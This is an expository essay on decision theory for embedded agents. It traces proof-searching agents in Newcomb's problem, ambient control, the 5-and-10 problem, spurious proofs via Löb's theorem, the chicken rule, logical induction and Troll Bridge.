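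Self-prediction alone doesn't produce cooperation. The paper proves that an embedded agent behaves exactly like a standard agent if its initial beliefs treat its policy and its environment as independent. Cooperation also depends on the agent's beliefs about its similarity to the other agent, which the paper defends by appeal to simplicity. A universe in which two agents share a program has a shorter description than one in which they have unrelated programs, so a prior that favours short descriptions always links the agent to its environment to some degree. But with these payoffs, the agent cooperates only if it thinks the other will match its choice with a probability above 0.75, and the result about simplicity doesn't guarantee a probability that high.

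If the agent's initial beliefs give some weight to the true universe, its predictions converge on what happens, including its own behaviour. In repeated games, such agents come close to an equilibrium in which each agent's actions are the best response to its own beliefs. But an agent that settles on defecting may never learn how others would respond if it cooperated.

Meulemans and colleagues remark that embedded agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. If every universe is deterministic, taking an action rules out all the universes in which the agent does something else, and the agent picks the action that leaves the most rewarding ones. Such an agent would take Bet 2. It would also pay the predictor who writes about termites, because it relies on the same conditional probabilities as the evidential theorist. Meulemans and colleagues adopt those probabilities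 partly because they allow new routes to cooperation and partly because current machine-learning models estimate them. They set aside functional decision theory because they consider it hard to formalise for sequences of decisions. Their theorems therefore establish how evidential agents of this kind behave, but not whether they choose well.

### Changing, causing and depending

"You can't change the past" is not a sufficient answer to someone who would take Bet 2, because agents in a deterministic world don't change facts about the future either. To change something is to make it first one way and then another. A cook changes an egg by breaking it, since it is whole at noon and broken at one o'clock. But he doesn't change the fact that it is broken at one o'clock, because in a deterministic world it was never true that it would still be whole by then. If control required changing facts,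 he would have no control over whether the egg breaks.

He does cause the egg to be broken at one o'clock, whereas you don't cause your copy to cooperate and Alice doesn't cause the past. Causal theorists can base their argument on this real difference without talking about change. But they also require more than causing, since they advise against throwing a second rock at a window that is about to break anyway.

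What matters to them is whether the fact depends on the decision, in the sense that it would have been different if the decision had been different. The theories disagree about what to hold fixed when we suppose a different decision:

| Fact | Does the decision cause it? | Does it depend on the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The egg is broken at one o'clock | Yes | Yes |
| The window breaks, with another rock on its way | Yes | No |
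| The copy cooperates | No | Causal theorists: no. Functional theorists: yes |
| The house has termites | No | No, though after the letter the decision is evidence about it |

The past needs more care because P is a fact about what the past state leads to, not simply about what that state was. Suppose someone stored your program on Monday and you make your choice on Friday. If they run the stored program on Saturday with Friday's inputs, it will print the choice you made. Your decision did not change Monday's code, but what that code leads to, given those inputs, is a fact about the output of your decision function. P is the same kind of fact. A functional theorist can therefore hold the whole past state fixed, suppose a different output, and let P vary with it. By that reasoning, Alice should take Bet 2.

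A causal theorist will point out that the same past under the same laws can't lead to a different act, so this supposition is a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that, but answer that a deterministic causal agent also imagines acts it can't perform. They conclude that any principled objection to controlling the output of one's function applies equally to controlling one's own physical act. The parallel is close but not exact, because a causal theorist who supposes a departure from the actual laws is imagining something that the laws of nature exclude but logic allows, while a functional theorist is imagining something that logic excludes as well.

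## How can a decision control a program that takes no input?

In functional decision theory, an agent has to suppose that its decision function returns something it doesn't return, but the theory has no general method for working out what would follow. Contributors to LessWrong worked on this problem, in a setting that can be written in a few lines of code, years before Yudkowsky and Soares published the theory.

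In that setting, both the agent and its world are constant programs, meaning programs that take no input. We can control what a doubling program returns by choosing the number we give it, but a program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 10 always returns 55, because its code alone fixes its output. If the world program returns the agent's payoff, its code fixes that payoff, and there seems to be nothing left to control. The agent's code fixes its action in the same way. Yet the payoff may be a million dollars with one agent written into the world program and a thousand with another, so we still need to know how a good agent chooses.

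### A little logic

A formal theory consists of a precise language, axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. A theorem is a statement that has a proof. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

The agents in this section can reason in Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers. Since logicians can encode programs as numbers, the theory can express statements such as "agent() = 1", which means that the program called agent returns 1. It can also prove every true statement of this kind, because a step-by-step record of the program's run can serve as a proof, though the proof may be very long.

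In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. So it is true whenever P is false, even if P and Q have nothing to do with each other. "If 7 is even, then eggs grow on trees" is true in this sense. For the same reason, a theory that proves a contradiction proves everything.

An agent can't choose sensibly among its actions by consulting every true conditional. If agent() returns 1, then "if agent() = 2, the payoff is a billion dollars" and "if agent() = 2, the payoff is nothing" are both true. The models below rely on the agent being able to prove only some of these conditionals.

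### Ranking the runs of programs

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what is now called updateless decision theory. It describes an agent that has access to its own source code S and to an input X containing all its memories and observations. To choose an output, the agent considers what would follow if S returned Y on input X instead of some other output Z.

The most immediate consequences are in programs that call S, since what they do next depends on the output Y they receive from it. Wei Dai calls these computational consequences. Logical consequences are a wider class that also includes effects on programs that never call S but call a different program, S′, that always gives the same output. The agent's choice also determines what S′ returns. The link can be partial, for example if S′ returns only the first digit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs.

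To include physical outcomes, Wei Dai treats the universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent may not know which program its universe is, so it has a list of candidates P₁, P₂ and so on. The agent ranks combinations of execution histories, (E₁, E₂, …), where E₁ is a complete record of what happens when P₁ runs, and so on. If it cares about each program separately, it can express its preferences by giving each program a probability and each run a utility. But the theory also allows other preferences. For example, an agent might want a symphony to exist in at least one of two worlds. How much it values the symphony in the first world then depends on whether the second world contains it, so no sum of separate utilities can represent what it wants.

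The agent chooses the output Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …),

where U is its utility function and P_Y is the probability it gives each combination of histories if its output is Y. These probabilities express uncertainty about logic, because each program's code already fixes how it runs.

Nesov's counterfactual mugging problem illustrates what "updateless" means. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that learns the coin landed heads and then considers only that case has no reason to pay. Wei Dai's agent keeps both runs in its calculation even when its input is "heads". If the predictor is always right, an agent that pays on heads ends with $0 in one run and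 $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 in both, so Wei Dai's agent pays.

An agent can still learn from what it observes after this change. Suppose it draws balls without replacement from an urn that starts with five red and five white balls, and before each draw it must state the probability that the ball will be red. The best rule for the whole series of draws is to answer 5/10 at first and 4/9 after one red ball. An agent that updated its beliefs after each draw would give the same answers. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, restates the theory in terms of such rules. The agent first finds the mapping from inputs to outputs with the highest expected utility, and then looks up the output for the input it has received.

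Wei Dai assigned estimating P_Y to a "mathematical intuition" subroutine but didn't say how it would work. In May 2010, in the discussion of AlephNeil's *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, Nesov objected that somebody would also have to tell the agent where it occurs in each world program. Wei Dai answered that nobody needs to, because S stands for the agent's actual source code, which the agent can obtain by quining, a programming trick that lets a program reproduce its own text. Nesov accepted this and concluded that part of the subroutine's job is to find the places from which the agent controls the world. The subroutine therefore has to provide most of what an account of control needs.

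### An agent that searches for proofs

In August 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, replaced mathematical intuition with a definite procedure. His example is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Slightly rewritten, with 1 for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both, the world program is

```
world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
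    extra  = 1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The first line of the calculation represents the prediction, the second represents the choice itself, and the last returns the total.

The agent has the source code of both programs. It goes through all proofs up to some maximum length and looks for theorems of the form

agent() = A → world() = U,

where the arrow means "if … then". When the search ends, it picks the theorem with the largest U and returns the corresponding A.

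Both theorems the agent needs are easy to prove. If agent() = 2, then the opaque box contains 0, the extra amount is 1,000, and the program returns 1,000. If agent() = 1, then the opaque box contains 1,000,000, the extra amount is 0, and the program returns 1,000,000. Neither proof requires analyzing the code of agent(). The agent compares the two payoffs, returns 1, and gets 1,000,000.

The agent does not return 2, so one of the two theorems has a false premise. The theorem the agent acts on has a true premise, because the agent makes it true by acting on the theorem. The conclusion is therefore also true, and the agent receives the payoff it expected. The agent compares its options by proving only conditionals, all of them true, so it never assumes a false statement of arithmetic, whereas a functional theorist assumes one when she sets F to an output it doesn't have.

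Slepnev restricts the model to worlds whose payoff depends only on what the agent returns. If a world program could read the agent's code, it could penalise agents for using any given method, including his, so no agent would do well in all such worlds.

### A predictor with different code

In Slepnev's program the call agent() appears twice, so it is easy to see where the agent's choice matters. We might think of those two places as a hidden input and of the agent as choosing what goes into them. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argues that this is a mistake. We could replace each call with the full code of agent(), and the program would then contain nothing that looks like a variable. To make the point clearer, he gives the predictor a program of its own:

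```
world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    extra  = 1,000 if agent() = 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The program agent2() is known to always return the same output as agent(), but its code need not resemble agent()'s.

Suppose the agent treats only the explicit call to agent() as under its control. It then compares replacing that call with 1 or with 2, leaving the rest of the program unchanged. Using 2 adds $1,000 to the total whatever agent2() returns, so the agent takes both boxes. But agent2() also returns 2, so the opaque box is empty and the agent gets $1,000.

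An agent that searches for proofs does better. From agent() = 1 and the fact that the two programs agree, it infers that agent2() = 1, so the opaque box is full and the total is 1,000,000. From agent() = 2 it infers that agent2() = 2, so the box is empty and the total is 1,000. It has now proved

[agent() = 1 → world2() = 1,000,000] and [agent() = 2 → world2() = 1,000].

Nesov calls this a moral argument for returning 1, meaning that the agent is justified in taking the action once it has proved the statement. The term has nothing to do with ethics.

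Nesov's third version makes the wrong answer more tempting. The program world3(action) is the same as world2(), except that its second line uses the parameter "action" where world2() calls agent(). The parameter's value is whatever agent() returns, so the problem hasn't changed. The prediction depends on the agent's output just as much as the parameter does, but the notation makes the parameter's dependence more visible. This makes the problem look like an ordinary control problem, in which one is given a function and looks for the input with the best output. Since world3(2) is always $1,000 more than world3(1), the best input seems to be 2. Nesov calls the resulting error explicit dependence bias.

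He fixes this by removing the parameter. He defines a new constant program, world3′(), as world3(agent()), which is the same as world2() when written out in full. The agent then has to work out from the definitions of agent() and world3′() how world3′() depends on agent(), and it finds the same moral argument as before.

The two calculations are consistent. If the agent returns 1, then world3(2) = 1,001,000 and world3′() = 1,000,000 are both true. The first equation gives the value of world3 for an input it doesn't receive, and the second gives what the agent actually gets. No agent in this problem can get 1,001,000, because that would require agent() and agent2() to return different outputs.

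Causal decision theory has the same bias when theorists formalise it with Pearl's interventions. Soares and Fallenstein note that this method requires a causal graph in which a single node represents the agent's action. In world2(), that node would be the call to agent(), and intervening on it would leave agent2() unchanged.

A causal theorist can accept every theorem in this section and still take both boxes. She can object that a conditional of this kind only rules out a true premise with a false conclusion, whereas she wants to know what her act would bring about. She can add that a real prediction happens before the choice, and that world2() leaves out the order of events because it only computes a payoff. This is a fair reply, but she then has to supply the missing information herself. Once we write out all the calls in world3′(), nothing in its code marks one piece as the act and another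 as a forecast, though the agent's payoff still depends on both.

### Why not try each action in turn?

One reader of Nesov's post argued that proofs are unnecessary because an agent with the world's source code can replace the call to itself with each possible action, run each resulting program and choose the action with the highest payoff. Nesov answered by pointing to world2().

The reader's method works in the original world(). Putting 1 in both places gives 1,000,000, putting 2 in both gives 1,000, and the agent returns 1. But world2() has only one call to replace. The code of agent2() still runs and returns the same value whatever replaces agent(), so replacing agent() with 2 always looks $1,000 better, just as in the causal theorist's calculation.

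Another risk is that the calculation never ends. If agent2() makes its prediction by running a copy of the agent, the agent runs world2(), which runs agent2(), which runs the agent again, and so on. A search for proofs up to a fixed length always ends, because the agent reasons about these programs without running them.

The reader could improve the method by replacing agent2() as well, but the agent would first have to establish that agent2() returns the same output as agent(), which is the inference Nesov wants it to make. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a later post on LessWrong, assigns the two tasks to separate modules. A simulator runs a program for a limited number of steps, and a correlator looks for proofs that two programs have the same output.

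Slepnev largely conceded a similar objection to his own model. He said that when the calls are easy to find, his agent adds little to simple substitution, apart from noticing a program like agent2(). He had aimed to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still consider actions it won't take. In Nesov's extension of the example, the world program contains agent1() and agent2(), but the agent knows its own code only as agent3(), which the world program never calls. If the agent can prove that all three programs return the same output, it can decide as before.

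### Deciding without knowing the decision

When an agent can't prove a statement in the time it has, it can usually only keep looking for a proof. It has another option when the statement is about its own decision. The agent normally can't find out whether "agent() = 1" is true before it decides, but it can make the statement true by returning 1. If it has also proved that agent() = 1 implies world2() = 1,000,000, then returning 1 determines that world2() returns 1,000,000. The code of world2() incorporated the agent's actual decision all along, but the agent did not know what that decision would be.

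It's less obvious why the agent doesn't also prove absurd things about the action it won't take. If it returns 1, then "agent() = 2 → world2() = 2,000" is true, just as "agent() = 2 → world2() = 1,000" is. Suppose it proved both. Then it could prove that agent() = 2 implies 1,000 = 2,000, which is a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it could go on to prove

agent() = 2 → world2() = 1,000,000,000.

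That is more than it expects from returning 1, so it would return 2. But then the premise of all these theorems would be true, and it would be provable in arithmetic that world2() returns 1,000, 2,000 and a billion. This can't happen if arithmetic is consistent, so the agent never finds two different payoffs for the same action, as long as its search is long enough to include the few extra steps. In this problem it finds the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000, so there can be no others, and it takes one box.

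The agent therefore has a description, which looks consistent to it, of a world in which it takes both boxes and gets $1,000. From outside, we can prove that no such world exists, because world2() returns 1,000,000 as a matter of arithmetic. Nesov suggests that the possible worlds agents seem to compare are only descriptions of this kind. The agent can derive them from the definition of the actual world, so the problem description doesn't need to include them.

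The agent can't follow the reasoning we just used to work out what it will do, because that reasoning assumes that arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. The agent also can't prove its output by recording its own run, because the record would have to include its whole search for proofs and so would be longer than any proof in the search.

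Nesov explains in a sequel, *Notion of preference in ambient control*, that the agent's method would break down if it found out what it was going to do. Suppose the agent is consistent, proves that it will return 2, and still has time to search. It can then prove that returning 1 leads to a payoff of 100,000, or any other figure, because the premise is false. If the figure is high enough, it returns 1, which contradicts what it proved. So a consistent agent of this kind can't prove its own decision while it still has time to use the proof. Levi thought that no agent can predict its choice while deliberating, and for this agent a similar claim follows from the way it decides.

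For the same reason, we can't let the agent reason from the axiom that it maximises utility. A commenter on Slepnev's post proposed an axiom that the agent doesn't take an action if another implies a higher payoff. From the two theorems about Newcomb's problem, the agent would infer that it doesn't return 2. Since "the agent returns 2" would then be false, it could prove that returning 2 implies a payoff of a billion dollars. By the same axiom, it would infer that it doesn't return 1 either, which leaves it with no action. Nesov answered that the rule that turns arguments into actions must stay outside the theory in which the agent looks for arguments, so that the agent acts on the rule without using it as a premise.

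Programs with other rules can prove what they will do without trouble. Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, had earlier considered one in *AI cooperation in practice*. The program searches for a proof that it returns 1, returns 1 if it finds one, and otherwise goes on to other outputs. Slepnev shows that it returns 1 if its search is long enough, even though such a proof seems to have no starting point. He uses Löb's theorem, which states that if a theory can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "this program returns 1". The program's code guarantees that if X has a short enough proof, the program will find it and return 1, which makes X true. A version of the theorem that accounts for proof length then implies that X has such a proof. Finding the proof gives the program no reason to do anything else, because its rule is to take the action it has proved it will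 take.

The same method lets two different programs cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each has access to the other's source code, looks for a proof that they both return the same output, and cooperates if it finds one. Slepnev shows that both find the proof, even if they use different proof systems and different limits on proof length. Against a program that always defects, such an agent finds no proof and defects. The outputs then match, but the agent can't prove this within its limit, because if it could, it would cooperate and the outputs would differ. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the logic of provability to construct agents that can cooperate with programs unlike themselves and never cooperate with one that defects. In such a pair, an agent's decision can make a difference to what the other does even if neither contains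 the other's code.

Slepnev pointed out that his cooperating programs don't maximise utility, because they only search for a proof that the outputs match. He doubted that this approach could be extended to an agent that maximises utility in every kind of game. If such an agent played against itself, it would produce a single fair solution to every bargaining problem, and he thought it very unlikely that such a solution exists.

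### Ambient control

Nesov calls this kind of control ambient control. The agent controls the world through any fact that it can infer from statements about its decision. Since it doesn't start from a particular place in the world, it also has to discover where its decision makes a difference, which may be in its own body, in a predictor's calculation or in several places at once.

To describe a decision problem, the approach also needs only the definition of the agent, the definition of the actual world and a way to evaluate the actual outcome. It doesn't need a list of the agent's locations, a graph of dependencies or utilities for worlds that don't exist. In world2(), a search for proofs finds the dependence, whereas functional decision theory needs a graph to supply it.

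But this works only if the agent can find a proof. If a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the agent can't prove that the prediction matches its choice, and it may be unable to prove anything about its payoff. Even when a proof exists, the agent may not be able to find it within its limit if the world is complicated. One commenter on Nesov's post considered this the most pressing problem and suggested that agents would need a system for uncertain proofs.

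Nesov had tried something like this in the discussion of Slepnev's model. The agent would look for theorems of the form

(X and agent() = A) → world() = U,

where X is an assumption it hasn't proved. It would give more weight to theorems with shorter assumptions and add up the weighted payoffs for each action. Slepnev found the flaw at once. X could simply be the statement "false", which is very short and implies any payoff one likes.

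Another possibility is to go back to Wei Dai's mathematical intuition and let the agent assign probabilities to the conditionals. A commenter on Slepnev's post showed that an agent can give high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements and still choose badly. Suppose the world program returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 if it returns anything else. The agent is 99 per cent sure that returning 1 implies a payoff of 1, and 99 per cent sure that returning 2 implies a payoff of 5. It returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than it could have had. Both statements are true, the first because the agent doesn't return 1. Like the gloomy cook, the agent underrates an option and so never tries it, and its beliefs contain no logical error that would reveal the mistake.

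## What can an agent prove about the actions it will not take?

Slepnev's agent compares its actions by proving statements of the form "if I do X, the outcome is Y". If the agent won't take an action, every such statement about that action is true, whatever Y is, because the premise is false. The agent chose well in Newcomb's problem because it could prove the sensible statement and none of the absurd ones. A small change in how an agent uses its proofs can make this fail.

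### Five dollars or ten

The standard example is a choice between a $5 note and a $10 note, for an agent that cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, write it as two programs. In slightly simplified form they are

```
universe():
    return 10 if agent() = 10, otherwise 5

agent():
    search for a proof of a sentence of the form
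        "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
         if agent() = 10 then universe() = y"
    if a proof turns up with x greater than y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. The rule looks sensible, because the agent takes the smaller note only if it has proved that the smaller note pays more. One would expect it to find no such proof and leave with $10. In fact, if its search is long enough, it leaves with $5.

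The sentence responsible is

P: if agent() = 5 then universe() = 5, and if agent() = 10 then universe() = 0.

If the agent takes the five, all of P is true. The second half looks false because the universe program returns 10 when the agent takes the ten, but if the agent takes the five, the premise of that half is false, which makes the half true. So a proof of P would make the agent take the five, which would make P true. This reasoning is circular and doesn't yet give us a proof of P.

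### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which let two programs cooperate in the last section, turns the circle into a proof. It states that if a theory can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true", it can also prove X. Surprisingly, then, a theory can prove this conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway. When X is "0 = 1", the conditional amounts to saying that the theory is consistent. A theory that could prove its own consistency could therefore also prove 0 = 1, which is another way to reach Gödel's result about consistency.

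An article in *Inference* explains the theorem by comparing it to Curry's paradox. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Julius Caesar was a frog". Suppose C is true. Then what it states holds, and since C is true, Caesar was a frog. This shows that if C is true, Caesar was a frog. That is C itself, so C is true and Caesar was a frog.

If we replace "is true" with "has a proof", the same pattern gives a sound argument. Let C be "if C has a proof, then X", and assume the theory can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true".

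1. Suppose C has a proof. The theory can check proofs, so it also proves "C has a proof".
2. From C and "C has a proof", the theory can derive X, so X has a proof.
3. By the assumption, X is then true.
4. We have shown that if C has a proof, X is true. But that is C, so we have just proved C.
5. Since C has a proof, X is true, and we have proved X.

In Curry's version step 3 costs nothing, which is why his argument can prove anything. In Löb's version somebody has to supply the assumption. In the choice between the two notes, the agent's own code supplies it:

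1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof. Since P gives 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, the agent returns 5.
3. The universe program then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second half of P has a false premise and is also true.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so the theory can prove it.
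6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, but the conclusion links an action to a misleading consequence, and the proof is why the agent doesn't take that action. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent has made no logical error to discover.

This agent is like the gloomy cook, except that it has a proof that the better option would go badly, while the cook was only convinced of it. The agent has assigned a sum of money to each option before choosing, and it is right about the option it takes, so it meets all five requirements for a notion of control.

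*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* illustrates the mistake with a simpler agent. This agent can do something mildly pleasant or something disastrous, and its rule is to do the disastrous thing if it can prove that it will. Such a proof would lead the agent to do what was proved, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and the agent does the disastrous thing. The rule is a bad one because a proof that you will do something is no reason to do it. The rule for the two notes works in much the same way. The theory can prove that taking the ten pays 10, so P, which gives the ten a payoff of 0, implies that the agent doesn't take it. A proof of P therefore amounts to a proof of "I take the five".

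*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the argument confuses "P has a proof" with "the agent's search finds a proof of P". The distinction matters because a proof longer than the search limit would not affect the agent. But versions of Löb's theorem that track proof length show that a long enough search would find the proof. The post's second objection, that the agent is looking for one particular sentence and not trying to maximise anything, is stronger. Demski and Garrabrant concede that they cheated slightly by making 5 the action that a proof triggers and 10 the default. If the two were swapped, the same bad reasoning would make the agent take the $10.

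### Promises that are too good

Spurious proofs can also make an untaken action look too good. Nesov pointed out that an agent that learns its own action too early can prove that some other action leads to a fortune, and will then switch to it. He showed that learning the outcome too early has the same effect. Suppose the agent has proved that the actual outcome is worth 1,000 and still has time to search for more proofs. It then proves that action 1 leads to an outcome worth 500. Together, these statements show that action 1 implies 500 = 1,000. From that contradiction the agent can prove that action 1 implies anything, including an outcome worth 100,000. That is higher than the value in any genuine proof, so the agent takes action 1. But then the outcome would have to be worth both 500 and 1,000, so the agent's theory was inconsistent all along.

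A consistent agent of this kind therefore never gets into that position. If it tries the action with the highest promised payoff, it makes the premise of every inflated promise true, and its theory would then contain a contradiction. Slepnev's agent, which takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, avoids the trouble with the two notes for the same reason. If it proved that the ten pays 0 as well as 10, it would still take the ten.

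The agent that takes the $5 stops at the first unfavourable comparison, so it never acts on the contradiction. As with the cook, overestimating an action leads the agent to take it, which refutes the estimate, but an underestimate persists because the agent avoids the action.

### Doing what you have proved you won't do

One remedy uses this difference by having the agent look, before it compares payoffs, for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once. This is known as the chicken rule. Nesov noted in a 2012 comment that the rule guarantees that the agent can't prove any action impossible unless its reasoning system is compromised.

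To see why, suppose the theory proves "I don't take the ten" and the agent finds the proof. The agent then takes the ten, and a step-by-step record of its run is a proof that it does, so the theory is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore contains no such proof for the agent to find, and the agent never takes the ten for this reason.

The rule also blocks the argument about the two notes. Since P implies that the agent doesn't take the ten, a proof of P would quickly lead to a proof of "I don't take the ten". The agent would then take the ten, get 10, and make P false. The theory can therefore no longer prove that if P has a proof, then P is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

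The rule ensures that, for each action, the agent's theory is compatible with the agent taking it, but not that the theory gives a sensible account of what would follow. The agent also can't prove that the rule will never take effect, because that would require proving that its own theory is consistent.

### Which proof comes first

Another remedy is for the agent to look for any proof about what its two actions pay, starting with the shortest, and take the action that pays more. It then takes the $10, because the honest proof, which has to follow the universe program's calculation, is only a few lines long. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this works in harder problems. An honest proof gets longer as the program gets more complicated, while a spurious proof can skip the calculation and stay short.

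Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory) shows how a designer could run into this problem by accident. It credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem. In the example, the agent gets 5 if it returns 1, and 10 otherwise. The agent receives a proof from a separate search routine and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action yields u and that not taking it yields at most u, the agent takes that action. By Löb's theorem, a routine that looks for such a proof about action 1 will find one, so the agent returns 1 and gets 5 instead of 10.

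Suppose the world program does a long calculation before it pays the 10. The genuine proof has to include this calculation, but the spurious proof for action 1 can omit it. A programmer might try to save time by having the routine look first at actions that are likely to have short proofs, but this could lead the agent straight to the spurious proof.

Ordering the search by outcome is safer. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a procedure that starts with the best outcome and checks, policy by policy, whether Peano arithmetic proves that the policy leads to it. (A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation.) The procedure selects the first policy with such a proof, and moves on to the next-best outcome only if no policy has one. With the two notes, it first looks for a proof that some policy leads to getting 10, finds one for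 taking the ten, and stops before any proof about getting 0 can affect the choice.

Soares and Fallenstein report a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that this procedure reliably finds the best policy with a provable outcome when it chooses for itself. If arithmetic proved that the procedure would not select a certain policy, it would also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then select it, and arithmetic would be inconsistent. As in Nesov's argument, a consistent theory doesn't prove false statements that promise good outcomes, because the agent would act on them.

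But the procedure has to detect when no proof exists, which no program can do in general. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they are defining the best policy and don't intend anyone to run the definition. If we limit the length of proofs so that a computer can run the procedure, the genuine proof for the best outcome may be too long, and the search then moves on to worse outcomes. The procedure also has no proof on which to base a choice if the outcome is a matter of chance.

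The procedure can fail even in trivial cases when it evaluates another program. Suppose a program could return High, Medium or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code just says to return Low. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't return Medium, and therefore also proves "if it returns Medium, the payoff is 3". If the procedure checks Medium before High, it recommends Medium. The program ignores the recommendation, so nothing reveals that Medium would really pay 2. So when the procedure succeeds in its own case, it does so because it would act on such a misleading conditional, not because it has a general method for finding out what untaken actions lead to. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether the question makes sense for such a simple program, and ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

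### Probabilities for mathematical claims

Proof is too demanding a standard for most decisions. An alternative is to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that the agent hasn't proved. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) that the dominant theories of choice don't do this, because they assume that an agent can carry out every relevant computation. On that assumption, an agent that knows its own code also knows what it will do.

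Soares and Fallenstein explain why such an agent can't use conditional probabilities to value an action it won't take. It would have to condition on "agent() = X", a false statement of arithmetic with probability zero, so the formula would give 0/0. To assign a value anyway, we would need to know what else would be true if a deterministic program broke the laws of logic and returned something other than what it returns, including which laws it would break and how that would affect other programs. Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear that these questions are meaningful, or that there is a satisfactory way to answer them.

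Two years later, *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal language and refines these probabilities over time. The statements include unsolved conjectures and claims about the outputs of long computations or the algorithm's own probabilities. The algorithm learns to predict patterns of truth and falsehood, often long before it could check the individual statements. An agent that uses it can give "I take the ten" a positive probability while the question is still open, so the division by zero needn't arise.

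An action can have positive probability and still lack a sensible conditional value. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose, with invented figures, that the better action is worth 10, the worse one is worth 5, and circuit damage subtracts 20. If the agent takes the better action, its circuits must have been damaged, so that action's conditional value is 10 − 20 = −10. The agent therefore takes the worse action, which keeps it true that it takes the better one only when damaged. The probabilities are all correct, but the −10 includes damage that the better action doesn't cause.

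Logical induction has the same weakness. Its probabilities are like prices in an imaginary market, where traders bet on mathematical statements and lose influence when they lose money. A trader can make a bet, conditional on the agent taking an action, that the outcome will be bad. If the resulting prices lead the agent to avoid the action, the bet is never settled. As *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains, the trader then loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round.

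The usual remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each action at random with a small probability ε. If it faces similar problems often enough, it collects evidence about every action, including those it would otherwise avoid. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. Exploration prevents an agent that learns from experience from ruling an action out, as the chicken rule does for an agent that relies on proofs.

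But the consequences of doing something at random can differ from those of doing it on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random exploration, the interviewer may still hire it, so the agent could learn that stealing benefits it. If it then adopted a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

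Probabilities have helped more with the related problem of whether an agent will keep its properties as it changes over time. Earlier work required agents to prove that their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle. Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. Those results don't settle what such an agent should believe about actions it doesn't take, where Löb's theorem can still cause trouble.

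### Troll Bridge

The best-known example is Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay on its own side, which is worth 0. If it crosses for a dumb reason, a troll blows up the bridge, which is worth −10. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the theory in which the agent reasons, is inconsistent.

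The agent looks for proofs about what each action pays and takes the action with the best provable payoff. Let Q be "if I cross, I get −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose Q has a proof, and suppose I cross.
2. I cross only if I have proved that crossing pays something better than −10. So arithmetic proves two different payoffs for crossing, and therefore proves that I don't cross.
3. But I do cross, and a record of my run proves it. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
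4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if Q has a proof, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q has a proof.

The agent doesn't cross the bridge. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, since one would expect it to be unsure. He doesn't object to the choice itself, because the agent can't prove that arithmetic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

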